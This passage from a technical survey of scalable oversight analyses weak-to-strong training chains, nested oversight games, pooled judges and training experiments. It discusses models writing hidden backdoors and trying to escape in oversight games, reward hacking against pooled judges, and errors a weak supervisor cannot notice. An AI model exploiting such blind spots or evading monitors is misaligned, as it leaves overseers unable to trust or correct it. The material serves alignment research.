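final error ≤ first supervisor's error − sum of the misfits

Under this assumption, no step could increase the error. But every model in the chain, including the small ones, would need to be able to represent the correct function. This is unlikely, because developers use a chain when smaller models can't do the task well. Each departure from the assumption also adds its own error term, and these terms can accumulate over many steps.

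The misfit can also be zero, because a larger model that can represent everything a smaller one can is able to copy it exactly. The bound then does not guarantee any gain. In the linear version of this mathematical model, a student that trains to the end does copy its supervisor exactly, so the largest model in the chain gives the same answers as the intermediate one. The chain could still beat direct supervision, because the intermediate model might filter out errors that the largest would have learned, but the developer could get the same result by stopping at the intermediate model.

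### Limits on refinement and repeated training

More weak labels don't necessarily remove the remaining errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) treats a strong pretrained model as a mixture of "concepts", such as personas it can adopt. Aligning the model means changing how often each persona appears. The weak supervisor demonstrates the right persona, but with its own mistakes.

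Training directly on these weak labels teaches the student their mistakes along with the persona. Somerstep and colleagues prove that this error doesn't disappear even with unlimited data. They count bootstrapping chains among the methods that train this way, but their proof covers only a single round of fitting.

An alternative is label refinement, in which the developer puts some weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, asks it for new answers, and trains it on those. This can correct many mistakes, because the strong model infers what the examples have in common and answers using its own knowledge. But it may still give some weight to the wrong persona when inferring which one the examples show. If that weight is 10%, about a tenth of the new labels will follow the wrong persona, and producing more labels in the same way does not change that proportion.

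Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealised procedure that does reach the correct answers as the data grows. It first identifies the strong model's personas, then estimates from the weak labels which one the supervisor was demonstrating, and uses the strong model's version of that persona. So part of the error that remains after refinement comes from how refinement uses the labels, not from the labels themselves. The procedure assumes that the weak model's version of each persona is closer to the strong model's version than to any other persona. Somerstep and colleagues don't expect it to be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

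The researchers tested a simplified version on a small persona task, with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model and older, smaller models as supervisors. Direct training on weak labels made the student less accurate. Refinement preserved its accuracy but only partly taught it the persona, while the idealised procedure did both. These results agree with the theory, though the task had only two personas and they designed it to fit the theory's assumptions.

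Work on random-feature networks gives an exact limit on how much one step in the chain can achieve. The first layer of these networks has fixed random weights, and training changes only how the network combines that layer's outputs. A wider network is therefore more capable. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) train a narrow network on correct answers to the best performance its width allows, then train an infinitely wide network on the narrow network's answers.

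The wide student, trained indefinitely, reproduces its teacher, mistakes included. But it learns simple patterns before complicated ones, and when the correct function is fairly simple, many of the teacher's mistakes lie in the complicated patterns. Stopping training at the right time therefore keeps most of what is correct and leaves out most of the mistakes.

If error is scaled so that a network that always answers zero has an error of 1, the student's error can't fall below the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.1 can at best produce a student with an error of about 0.01. Medvedev and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2025, and Oliveira and Paquette show that a student can come within a constant factor of it when the correct function has only one level of complexity. Functions that mix several levels may improve less, because the student needs to stop training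 at different times for different levels. The formulas are approximations that closely matched simulations, and the results for the actual networks depend on an unproved assumption about how accurate the approximation is.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that limiting the student's resources is enough to prevent copying in a random-feature model, even without early stopping. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) studies regularization, which penalises overly complicated solutions, and finds that a student can outperform its teacher if it is better regularized.

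None of these results determines what a long chain can do. The proof of the squared bound assumes that the teacher learned from correct answers, which is true only at the first step of a chain, so the theorem neither limits later steps nor shows that they can help. Even if the bound applied at every step, it would hardly limit the chain, because the lowest possible error would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001.

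In repeated pseudo-labelling, an older technique, a model learns from a few correct labels, labels a fresh batch of data, trains on both, and repeats the process over many rounds. In *Information-Theoretic Characterization of the Generalization Error for Iterative Semi-Supervised Learning*, He, Yan and Tan (2022) calculate how the gap between the model's loss on new data and its loss on training data changes when the data form two bell-shaped clusters. The gap shrinks for a few rounds and then levels off if the clusters overlap little, but grows from round to round if they overlap a lot. Experiments on images of digits and objects showed the same pattern, and regularization reduced the growth.

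This suggests that repetition helps most when the task is already easy, but the result doesn't bound a chain's errors. The gap measures overfitting, so a model that is equally bad on old and new data can still have a small gap. Unlike a chain, the procedure also reuses the correct labels in every round and never moves to a larger model.

### When a chain beats one large step

No theorem covers the whole chain, but simple arithmetic can show what the chain needs to outperform direct supervision. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak supervisor scores 30, and that training on correct labels would bring an intermediate model to 45 and the largest model to 60.

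If each small step recovers half of its gap (a PGR of 0.5), the intermediate model rises from 30 to 37.5. It then supervises the largest model, which recovers half of the gap between 37.5 and 60 and reaches 48.75. If training the largest model directly on the weak supervisor's labels has a PGR of only 0.3, the model reaches 39, which is 9.75 points lower than with the chain.

The chain can outperform a single direct step even when the direct step has the higher PGR. If each small step has a PGR of 0.4, the intermediate model reaches 36 and the largest model reaches 45.6, while a direct step with a PGR of 0.5 brings the largest model to 45.

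In general, let *p* be the PGR of each small step and let *r* be how far the intermediate ceiling lies along the way from the weak score to the final ceiling, which is 0.5 in this example. The chain recovers

*p* + *p*(1 − *p*)*r*

of the whole gap, and it beats the direct route if this is more than the direct PGR. When all steps have the same PGR, the chain always wins. The calculation builds that advantage in, because the largest model recovers part of the distance to its own ceiling whichever supervisor it has, and the intermediate model gives it a better starting score.

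All of this assumes that PGR does not fall when the supervisor was itself weakly trained, which is doubtful for two reasons. First, the last step has a wider gap to cover. In the example with a PGR of 0.5, the intermediate model scores 37.5 when it becomes a supervisor, rather than the 45 it would reach with correct labels, so the last step covers 22.5 points instead of 15. Second, the intermediate model has already removed the easiest errors, and the next student may learn the remaining ones more easily.

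How much PGR can fall before the chain loses its advantage depends on the case.

| PGR of the step to the intermediate model | Direct result | PGR at which the last step only matches the direct result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 45 | 0.375 |

The 48.75 result has a lot of room for error, but the 45.6 result has almost none, since a drop in PGR from 0.4 to 0.375 in the last step would cancel the gain. If the largest model only copied the intermediate one, the chain would stop at 37.5 or 36 and do worse than the direct route in both cases. To predict whether a chain will help, a developer therefore needs to measure PGR with supervisors trained on a weaker model's labels, because the usual experiment trains the supervisor on correct labels.

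### Errors that every model shares

PGR also doesn't show which errors a chain removes. Every model in the chain may make some of the same mistakes, for example because they all learned the same popular misconception from web text.

Another illustration shows how much this matters. The first supervisor is wrong on 40% of questions. Every model in the chain shares the errors on 10 of those 40 percentage points, and each training step corrects 40% of the remaining errors. After *n* steps, the error rate is

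10 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ

| Training steps | Error rate | Part that every model shares | Shared part as a proportion of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10 points | 25% |
| 1 | 28% | 10 points | 36% |
| 2 | 20.8% | 10 points | 48% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 10 points | 61% |

The error rate never falls below 10%, however long the chain is. If there were no shared errors and each step corrected 40% of the total, three steps would bring it down to 8.6%. Early progress can be misleading because the first step removes 12 percentage points and the third removes about 4, although each corrects the same proportion of the correctable errors.

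As the other errors disappear, each student agrees with its supervisor more often. A developer without correct labels might take this agreement as evidence that the answers are reliable, even though the two models also agree on mistakes more often. Direct supervision wouldn't remove shared errors either, since the largest model makes them too. The developer would need information from outside the chain to correct them.

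The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that students never introduce mistakes. Suppose each model makes mistakes on 5% of the questions that its supervisor got right, and that later models can correct these new errors at the same rate as the others. The error rate then goes from 40% to 31%, 26% and 23%, and levels off at 20% instead of 10%, where each step adds as many errors as it removes.

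### Nested oversight

Bootstrapping can also work without training on weak labels, by trusting each model that passes a check to oversee the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and estimate how often it would work. They treat each check as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it.

They ran four games with a set of 14 models from early 2025 and earlier, leaving out one model in Debate and one in Wargames. Models played both roles against each other, and each received two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Elo ratings come from chess and convert a difference in rating into a probability of winning. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

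1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues chose the ratings whose predicted win rates best matched the results. They then compared them with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to be flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and flatten again once it plays as well as the game allows. A simple counting game showed all three phases.

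They estimate the chance that several rounds of oversight all succeed by dividing the gap in general ability into equal steps and multiplying together the overseer's chances of winning each step. They repeat this for 1 to 20 steps and choose the number with the highest product.

One theoretical example shows the trade-off. The final model is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point to a rating in the game, and an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability.

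| Steps | Opponent's lead in the game at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 points | 55% | 16% |

Two steps are best here. Smaller steps are easier to win, but each extra step is another chance to fail. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches the general gap multiplied by ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points. Splitting the gap helps only if the game favours the overseer against an opponent of equal ability. Otherwise, a single step is best. In the PGR calculation, by contrast, an intermediate model always helps as long as PGR stays the same, because a partly successful training step still counts.

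Engels and colleagues applied this method to their four games, with a general gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final model.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success with the best number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify a hidden enemy through discussion and votes | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
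| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improve, opponents stay about the same | 9.4% |

Success falls further as the gap grows. The 51.7% estimate for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. It is much higher than the figures for the other games, but random players almost never win those. The debate estimate also comes from only 20 questions, all from a dataset about common misconceptions. On another dataset, more capable models were not clearly better judges.

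In the code setting, more capable opponents won more often because they wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of less capable models. The steep rise in the opponents' ratings therefore reflects programming ability more than deception, and it might level off once every model can write a working backdoor.

The estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so a gap of 400 must include untested abilities. Engels and colleagues assume the lines stay straight over this distance and no model reaches a plateau. They also told the models to deceive instead of training them to, so the opponents may have deceived less persistently or less skilfully than trained models would.

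Finally, multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and acknowledge that connections between steps could make errors better or worse. For example, an overseer might pass a model with a hidden flaw, and that model might miss the same flaw in its successor. In the two-step example, each step succeeds 43% of the time, which gives an overall success rate of 18% if the steps are independent. Without that assumption, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0% to 43%.

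## Mathematical results on pooling several supervisors

The benefit of pooling, like that of nested oversight, depends on whether errors are independent. Suppose nine judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least five judges are, which happens 90% of the time. With three such judges the figure is 78%, and with 25 it is 98%.

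This is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter's accuracy is below 50%, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, as with Christiano's three copies that each fail on a question 60% of the time.

### The effective number of votes

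Voting improves accuracy less when judges make the same errors. Let *K* be the number of judges, *p* the accuracy of each, and *ρ* the correlation between any two judges' errors. The correlation is 0 if judges err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If each judge is right 70% of the time and *ρ* = 0.44, then when one judge is wrong, another is wrong 61% of the time, compared with 30% for independent judges.

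To see what this costs, count each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single vote then has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and any two votes have covariance *ρp*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total is the sum of *K* variances and *K*(*K* − 1) covariances. Dividing by *K*² gives the variance of the share of judges who are right:

*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) / *K*

For *m* independent judges, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

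*m* = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

The formula comes from survey research, where people from the same household or town give similar answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.44 when they chose between pairs of answers. Nine divided by 1 + 8 × 0.44 is 1.99, so the panel was worth about two independent votes.

| Judges | Effective votes if *ρ* = 0.1 | Effective votes if *ρ* = 0.44 |
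|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.3 |

The last row is 1/*ρ*, the upper limit however many judges are pooled. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains that the variance of the vote share cannot fall below *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*, because extra judges average out only the errors they don't share.

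This ceiling assumes that all pairs of judges stay equally correlated as the panel grows. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cautions that the ceiling isn't a general limit for panels with a more complicated structure. For example, suppose nine judges form three groups of three, with a correlation of 0.44 inside each group and none between groups. The average correlation is then 0.11, and the panel is worth 4.8 votes. Adding more groups, each independent of the others, would keep raising that number.

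The effective number of votes describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a very large panel fails only on questions where each judge has less than a 50% chance of being right. Two invented panels show the difference. In both, the judges are right 70% of the time on average and have a correlation of about 0.11.

| Panel | Accuracy of each judge | Majority of nine | Majority of a very large panel |
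|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven difficulty | 85% on half of the questions, 55% on the rest | 81% | 100% |
| Shared misconception | 75% on nine tenths of the questions, 25% on the rest | 86% | 90% |

With nine judges, the panel with a shared misconception does better. Adding judges eventually makes the other panel almost perfect, but it makes the first panel more certain to be wrong on the tenth of the questions that the misconception affects. A developer who measured only accuracy and correlation could not tell the two panels apart.

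Bounds based only on the judges' accuracy and the correlation between them are loose. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives an upper limit on the majority's error rate that rises with the correlation *ρ*. For nine independent judges with 70% accuracy, the limit is 37%, although their majority is wrong only 10% of the time. At a correlation of 0.44, the limit is about 73%. Correlation therefore weakens the guarantee, but the bound can't be used to work out how much accuracy the panel loses.

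### What bagging, boosting and label models assume

Machine learning has older methods for combining imperfect models, and each makes a different assumption about errors.

Bagging trains copies of one model on random resamples of the same labelled data and averages their answers. It assumes that many of the copies' mistakes result from which examples each copy happened to be trained on. Averaging reduces these mistakes, though less than it would for independent models, because the copies' training data overlap. If the labels contain a systematic error, every copy can learn it, and averaging then does not remove it.

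Boosting trains models one after another, giving extra weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong, and then combines the models by weighted vote. Their errors don't have to be independent, because each new model is pushed to correct the previous ones, but every new model must beat guessing on the reweighted examples. If each is right on at least 60% of them by weight, a standard result guarantees that 200 models together get no more than about 2% of the training examples wrong.

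Boosting trains each new model to focus on the examples that earlier models got wrong, meaning those where they disagreed with the training label. With labels from a weak supervisor, these would include examples the supervisor mislabeled, so boosting would train later models to reproduce the supervisor's errors.

A label model estimates each supervisor's accuracy from how often the supervisors agree, without needing any correct answers, then gives the more accurate ones more weight. The usual assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the correct answer is fixed, one supervisor's mistake gives no information about another's.

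The estimate is easiest to follow for yes-or-no questions when each supervisor is equally accurate on both kinds. Let *c* be twice a supervisor's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Supervisors 1 and 2 then agree with probability (1 + *c*₁*c*₂)/2. Their agreement rate therefore reveals the product *c*₁*c*₂, and three supervisors give three products:

*c*₁² = (*c*₁*c*₂)(*c*₁*c*₃) / (*c*₂*c*₃)

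Suppose supervisors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so *c*₁ is 0.8 and supervisor 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for supervisor 2 and 70% for supervisor 3. The calculation also assumes that the supervisors are better than guessing, since three supervisors whose accuracies were equally far below 50% would agree just as often.

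Shared errors can make these estimates badly wrong. Suppose all three supervisors are 70% accurate, but supervisors 1 and 2 are copies that always give the same answer, while supervisor 3 is independent. Each copy then agrees with supervisor 3 on 58% of questions. From these agreement rates, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copies and 58% for supervisor 3. Supervisor 3's answers would therefore have no effect on the label model's output.

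Dawid–Skene, a widely used label model, gave little or no improvement over a plain majority vote of Kohli's nine judges. Across four datasets, its accuracy ranged from 1.3 percentage points below the majority vote's to 0.8 points above it. Weighting the judges by their accuracies, measured with correct labels, added at most 0.2 points, since better weights can't supply information that none of the judges has.

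### What the student inherits from a pool

Voting and label models aim to make the pooled labels as accurate as possible. Li and Cai show that this can be the wrong aim when a student will learn from those labels, because the student inherits only the errors that it can represent. Their formula for a linear student extends to a weighted pool of *m* supervisors, where the student's expected squared error is

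*A* + ‖*P*(*w*₁*e*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*e*ₘ)‖²

As before, *A* is the student's error with correct labels, and *P* keeps the part of an error that the student can represent. The weights on the supervisors' labels, *w*₁ to *w*ₘ, add up to 1. Each supervisor's error, *e*₁ to *e*ₘ, is a function that gives the supervisor's answer minus the correct answer for every possible question. The squared double bars denote the average squared error over all questions.

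*P* is a projection, hence the name "projection student". If the student can represent the correct function, *A* is zero. With a single supervisor, the formula then gives an exact version of the misfit theorem.

The formula also explains why equally accurate supervisors produce students with different errors in Li and Cai's two worlds. In both worlds, *A* is 2 and the supervisors' error splits into a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. The worlds differ only in which part the student can represent.

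| World | Error the student can represent | Error it filters out | Supervisors' error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly filterable | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Mostly imitable | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

In the second world, the student would do better by not training on these labels and using the supervisors' answers as they are.

The same effect changes how a developer should weight supervisors. Suppose the first supervisor has a squared error of 20, of which the student would inherit 1, and the second has an error of 5, of which the student would inherit 4. Suppose also that their errors are uncorrelated, both in the inherited part and in the rest. The pooled labels are most accurate when the second supervisor gets 80% of the weight, and the student then inherits an error of 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 4 = 2.6. Reversing the weights reduces this to 0.8, although the labels become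 much less accurate. Li and Cai prove that choosing weights for label accuracy can make the inherited error any number of times larger than it needs to be.

Correlation between the supervisors' errors can be misleading in the same way. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two supervisors have uncorrelated errors, and pooling them halves the error in the labels from 2 to 1. The student gains nothing, because both supervisors make the same mistake in the part of the labels that the student can represent. In another example, the errors are positively correlated, and adding the second supervisor can't make the labels more accurate. Yet a student that learns from the second supervisor filters out all of that supervisor's errors. The effective number of votes therefore measures the value of a panel's verdicts, but doesn't determine how much a student will gain from learning them.

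### Why the right weights require some correct labels

Unlabelled questions can show where supervisors disagree, but not who is right. If one supervisor answers 12 and the other 8, equal weights are ideal if the correct answer is 10, but the first supervisor should get all the weight if it is 12. Any error the supervisors share leaves their disagreement unchanged.

Li and Cai prove that unlimited unlabelled data doesn't solve this problem. They construct two worlds that differ only in the correct answers. Each of two supervisors answers every question the same way in both worlds, so students trained on those answers are also the same in both. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other. Training a student on the first supervisor alone lowers the error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other. Without any correct labels, no procedure can guarantee a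 smaller expected loss from its choice of weights than equal weighting does.

Very little information is missing, however. If *s* is a student's answer and *f* the correct one, the student's expected squared error is

average of *s*² − 2 × average of *s* × *f* + average of *f*²

The developer can calculate the first average from unlabelled questions. The last average is the same for every student, so it cancels when the developer compares two students. Only the middle average requires correct answers. With *m* supervisors, the developer has to estimate at most *m* − 1 such averages, and can do so from a random sample of correctly labelled questions.

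With *n* such labels, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

*V* × (*m* − 1) / *n*

where *V* is an upper limit on the expected square of a label. If *V* is 1, then 100 correct labels for five supervisors keep the expected extra error to 0.04 or less. The size of the student doesn't enter into it. Training the student on correct labels alone would usually take many more of them, because the developer would have to estimate the whole function and not just a few weights. Li and Cai find that weak supervisors are worth using when correct labels are scarce compared with the complexity of the task and some weighted pool captures most of the correct function. As correct labels accumulate, the advantage disappears, since no choice of weights can remove the error that remains in the best pool.

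Extra assumptions can further reduce the number of labels needed. If the developer knows exactly how each supervisor learned from the correct function, this may determine some of the unknown numbers. A label model can also help, but the usual assumption that supervisors err independently isn't enough. Each supervisor's error needs to be uncorrelated with the answers of students trained on the other supervisors. If that holds and there are at least three supervisors, only one unknown number remains for choosing the weights, however large the pool is. Unlabelled data can't confirm that this assumption holds.

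A random sample can also miss rare cases. If a type of question makes up 1% of the total, a random sample of 100 labels has a 37% chance of including none of that type. If supervisors do unusually well or badly on those questions, the chosen weights may be far from the best ones.

These results all assume squared error and a student that learns linearly, as when only the last layer of a network is trained on fixed features. For such a student, training on a mixture of labels gives the same result as training a separate student on each supervisor and averaging the students' answers. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the features, so labels from one supervisor could change what the student learns from another. Even choosing a different stopping time for each mixture of labels makes the learning nonlinear. Li and Cai leave open how classification losses change the results.

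The experiments also don't show how often a supervisor's accuracy is a misleading guide to its value to the student in practice, because they all use synthetic data. The rank correlation between the two was 0.34 in a pool built with structured errors and 0.70 when the errors pointed in random directions.

### Pools under optimization

In the results above, the supervisors' labels are fixed before the student learns from them. In RLHF, the student writes new answers and the supervisors score them. The student can then find answers that the supervisors overrate, which researchers call reward hacking. Pooling offers some protection, because when one supervisor overrates an answer, the others may not.

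Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much protection it offers. They split each judge's error on an answer into a part *c* that all judges share and a part *u* that is peculiar to that judge. If the parts are independent of each other, the average score of *K* judges has an error variance of

Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*K*

More judges reduce the second term but leave the first as it is. The expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean, is

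Var(*u*) × (*K* − 1)/*K*

Disagreement among judges reflects only the individual part of their errors, so judges can disagree a lot while their average is accurate, or agree closely on an answer that they all overrate. As with Li and Cai's weights, the judges' scores cannot reveal the shared part, because raising an answer's true quality by some amount and lowering every judge's error by the same amount would leave the scores unchanged.

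The simplest way to optimise against a pool is to have a model write *N* answers and keep the one with the highest average score. That answer tends to be one whose errors happen to be favourable. If errors follow a bell curve with variance *v* for the average score, the pool overrates the winner in expectation by at most

√(2*v* ln *N*)

apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt, which doesn't affect the choice. The winner's true quality falls short of the best available answer's by at most twice this amount on average.

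The bound grows slowly with *N*, but shared error greatly reduces the benefit of extra judges. The bound for one judge choosing among 32 answers is the same as for nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 choosing among about 1,000, or for an unlimited number of such judges choosing among about 2,600. Nine independent judges would reach the same bound with about 35 trillion answers.

Afrin and Shihab checked the bounds in simulations where the errors followed a bell curve, and none of the averages exceeded them. The actual loss of quality was never more than 12% of its bound, so a developer can't use the formula to forecast the loss.

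They also tested five real judges on school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. On average, the full pool chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge (confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overrated its choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores was clearly better than a simple average at choosing correct answers. The model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test gives little idea of how the pool would do with a stronger model.

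To measure shared error, a developer needs an independent source of the truth. Researchers often use a stronger judge, but subtracting its score from the others' also transfers its mistakes to all of them, which looks the same as a real shared error. Using two reference judges solves the problem if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to those of the pool, because the mistakes then cancel in the calculation. Real judges may not meet this condition. Two reference judges from different model families agreed only moderately on the mathematics answers, with a rank correlation of 0.42, and their correlation on open-ended prompts was −0.21.

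The guarantees cover choosing among a finite number of answers and don't extend to full RLHF. They hold even when a model adapts its later answers to the scores of earlier ones, but only if the judges' errors on each new answer average out to zero given everything that came before. This condition can fail because training rewards the model for moving towards answers that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab ran a small experiment with actual preference training, but its three random seeds were too few to show whether their way of selecting training data from the judges' disagreements helped.

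## Training experiments with intermediate models

In theory, a chain gives each new student a better supervisor than the previous student had. This helps only if models trained on weak labels are good teachers, which is an unproven assumption in the mathematical models. Training experiments show that a chain can make the final model more accurate. The gain varies by task and was largest when researchers removed most of the wrong labels before training each new model.

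### Chess, language tasks and reward models

Burns and colleagues tested chaining mainly on chess puzzles from the website Lichess. Their chain had three training steps, with two models of intermediate size between the weak supervisor and the largest model. They compared this with direct supervision of the largest model.

As the student grew, accuracy levelled off under direct supervision but kept rising with the chain, and the largest students gained the most from chaining. Chaining was the best method the researchers found for chess. In preliminary experiments on the other tasks, it brought only small gains on language datasets and none on reward modelling.

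Burns and colleagues attribute the difference to how PGR changes as the gap between supervisor and student widens. On chess, PGR fell, so three small steps avoided the loss that came with one big step. On the other tasks, PGR rose or stayed about the same, so there was no such loss to avoid.

This explanation may be incomplete, because a chain should have a slight advantage even when PGR is the same at every step. With a PGR of 0.1, typical of reward modelling, and one intermediate model halfway up, the chain would recover about 0.145 of the gap. The preliminary experiments may have been too noisy to detect such a small gain, or PGR may have fallen once the supervisor had itself been trained on weak labels.

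### A chain that passed on wrong facts

A student should learn what its supervisor is trying to teach without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, designed a task that measures these two things separately. They told small chat models to answer questions in the voice of a pirate, then trained a stronger model on the answers. They did not give the stronger model this instruction, so it had to learn the style from the answers, ideally without also learning their factual errors.

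The small models made many factual errors. For example, Falcon-7B wrote that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. The actor was Paul Newman, and GPT-3.5 Turbo named him correctly when it answered the same question in the style of a pirate. The stronger model could therefore already give the correct answer, and imitating its supervisor could only make it less accurate on this question.

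In the chain, each small model supervised GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then supervised GPT-4o-mini. The researchers compared this chain with two other methods. The first, label refinement, trained the strong model on new answers that it wrote after seeing some of the weak model's answers. The second trained the strong model on two answers to every question, one from the weak model and one of its own. This second method replaced the confidence term that Burns and colleagues had used, because outside researchers couldn't add that term to OpenAI's models.

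GPT-4o then scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style, on 100 questions each from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval, which contains general requests. The table shows averages over the four weak supervisors.

| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
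| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Weak and own answers together | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

The chain taught the style at least as well as refinement did, but the content of its answers was much worse. Somerstep and colleagues found that the chain protected the final model's accuracy to some extent but still damaged it too much. The intermediate model passed on the small models' weaknesses even though it was far more capable than they were. Results were worst with Falcon as the first supervisor, with content scores of 2.9 on TruthfulQA and 3.2 on AlpacaEval.

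The contrast with chess comes partly from how success is measured. Somerstep and colleagues compare a student with the same strong model without any weak supervision, instead of using PGR. The starting models also differed. Burns and colleagues began with pretrained models that had no further training, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini had already been trained as assistants and answered questions well, so imitating a weaker model could worsen their answers more.

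### Errors that the weak supervisor would miss

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, looked at which questions a student gets wrong when it has two conflicting goals. A weak supervisor taught the student to prefer the more harmless of two answers, while the student also trained on correctly labelled examples of helpful answers. The helpfulness goal made it fail some harmlessness questions that it would otherwise have got right.

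The most worrying of these new errors are on questions that the strong model understands and the weak supervisor doesn't, because the supervisor wouldn't notice them. Yang and colleagues call their share the deception score:

deception score = new errors that only the strong model could recognise / all new errors

A model counts as knowing the answer if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right choice a probability of at least 75%. If the second goal causes 100 new errors, and 40 of them are on questions whose answers the strong model knows and the supervisor doesn't, the score is 0.4. In the experiments, the score generally rose with the gap between the strong model and the supervisor.

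Despite its name, the deception score doesn't measure intent. In one example, a user asks how to steal electricity. One answer lists methods and the other suggests legal help with energy bills. GPT-2, the weak supervisor, gave the harmless answer a probability of 43%, while Mistral-7B trained on correct labels gave it 99%. A Mistral-7B student trained only on GPT-2's labels gave it 53%. With the helpfulness data added, this fell to 30%, and the example counted towards the deception score. Training on helpful answers could cause such a change by teaching the student to favour answers that do what the user asked, even if the student knew nothing about its supervisor's blind spots.

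Yang and colleagues then tested whether a chain reduces the problem. Each chain had three stages, and the final student was always Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The supervisors came from the older GPT-2 and OPT families.

1. The weak supervisor trained on 4,000 correctly labelled examples and labelled another 4,000.
2. An intermediate model trained on those weak labels, then relabelled the first 4,000 examples with its own answers.
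3. Mistral-7B trained on the intermediate model's labels together with the helpfulness data.

An intermediate model made Mistral-7B more accurate and consistently lowered its deception score, but did not eliminate deception. The researchers suggest that the intermediate model can correctly answer some questions that the weak supervisor can't, which leaves fewer questions that the student can get wrong without detection.

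The score is always based on the original supervisor's and Mistral-7B's knowledge, which helps the comparison because adding an intermediate model doesn't change which questions count. But the score is a proportion, so it can fall while the number of unnoticeable errors rises. For example, it would drop from 0.4 to 0.3 if a chain raised unnoticeable errors from 40 out of 100 new errors to 45 out of 150. The higher accuracy makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The researchers also ran each experiment only once, so small differences between intermediate models may be noise.

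When Yang and colleagues kept only the labels that the weak supervisor had got right with high confidence, the deception score did not improve. Filters that remove wrong labels may therefore leave this kind of error in place, since it comes from a second training goal and not from mistakes in the labels.

### A model that learns from its own labels

If repeated training were enough to improve a model, the same model could keep labelling data for itself, and a developer wouldn't need larger models at each step. *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) tested this with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on eight datasets covering mathematics, planning, commonsense reasoning and science.

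A student model trained on labels from the next smaller model and outperformed it. The student then relabelled the same examples, and a second copy of it trained on the new labels. In all three pairs of models, the second copy gave fewer correct answers than the first. Mixing the student's labels with the original weak labels worked better than using the student's labels alone, but worse than using the weak labels alone.

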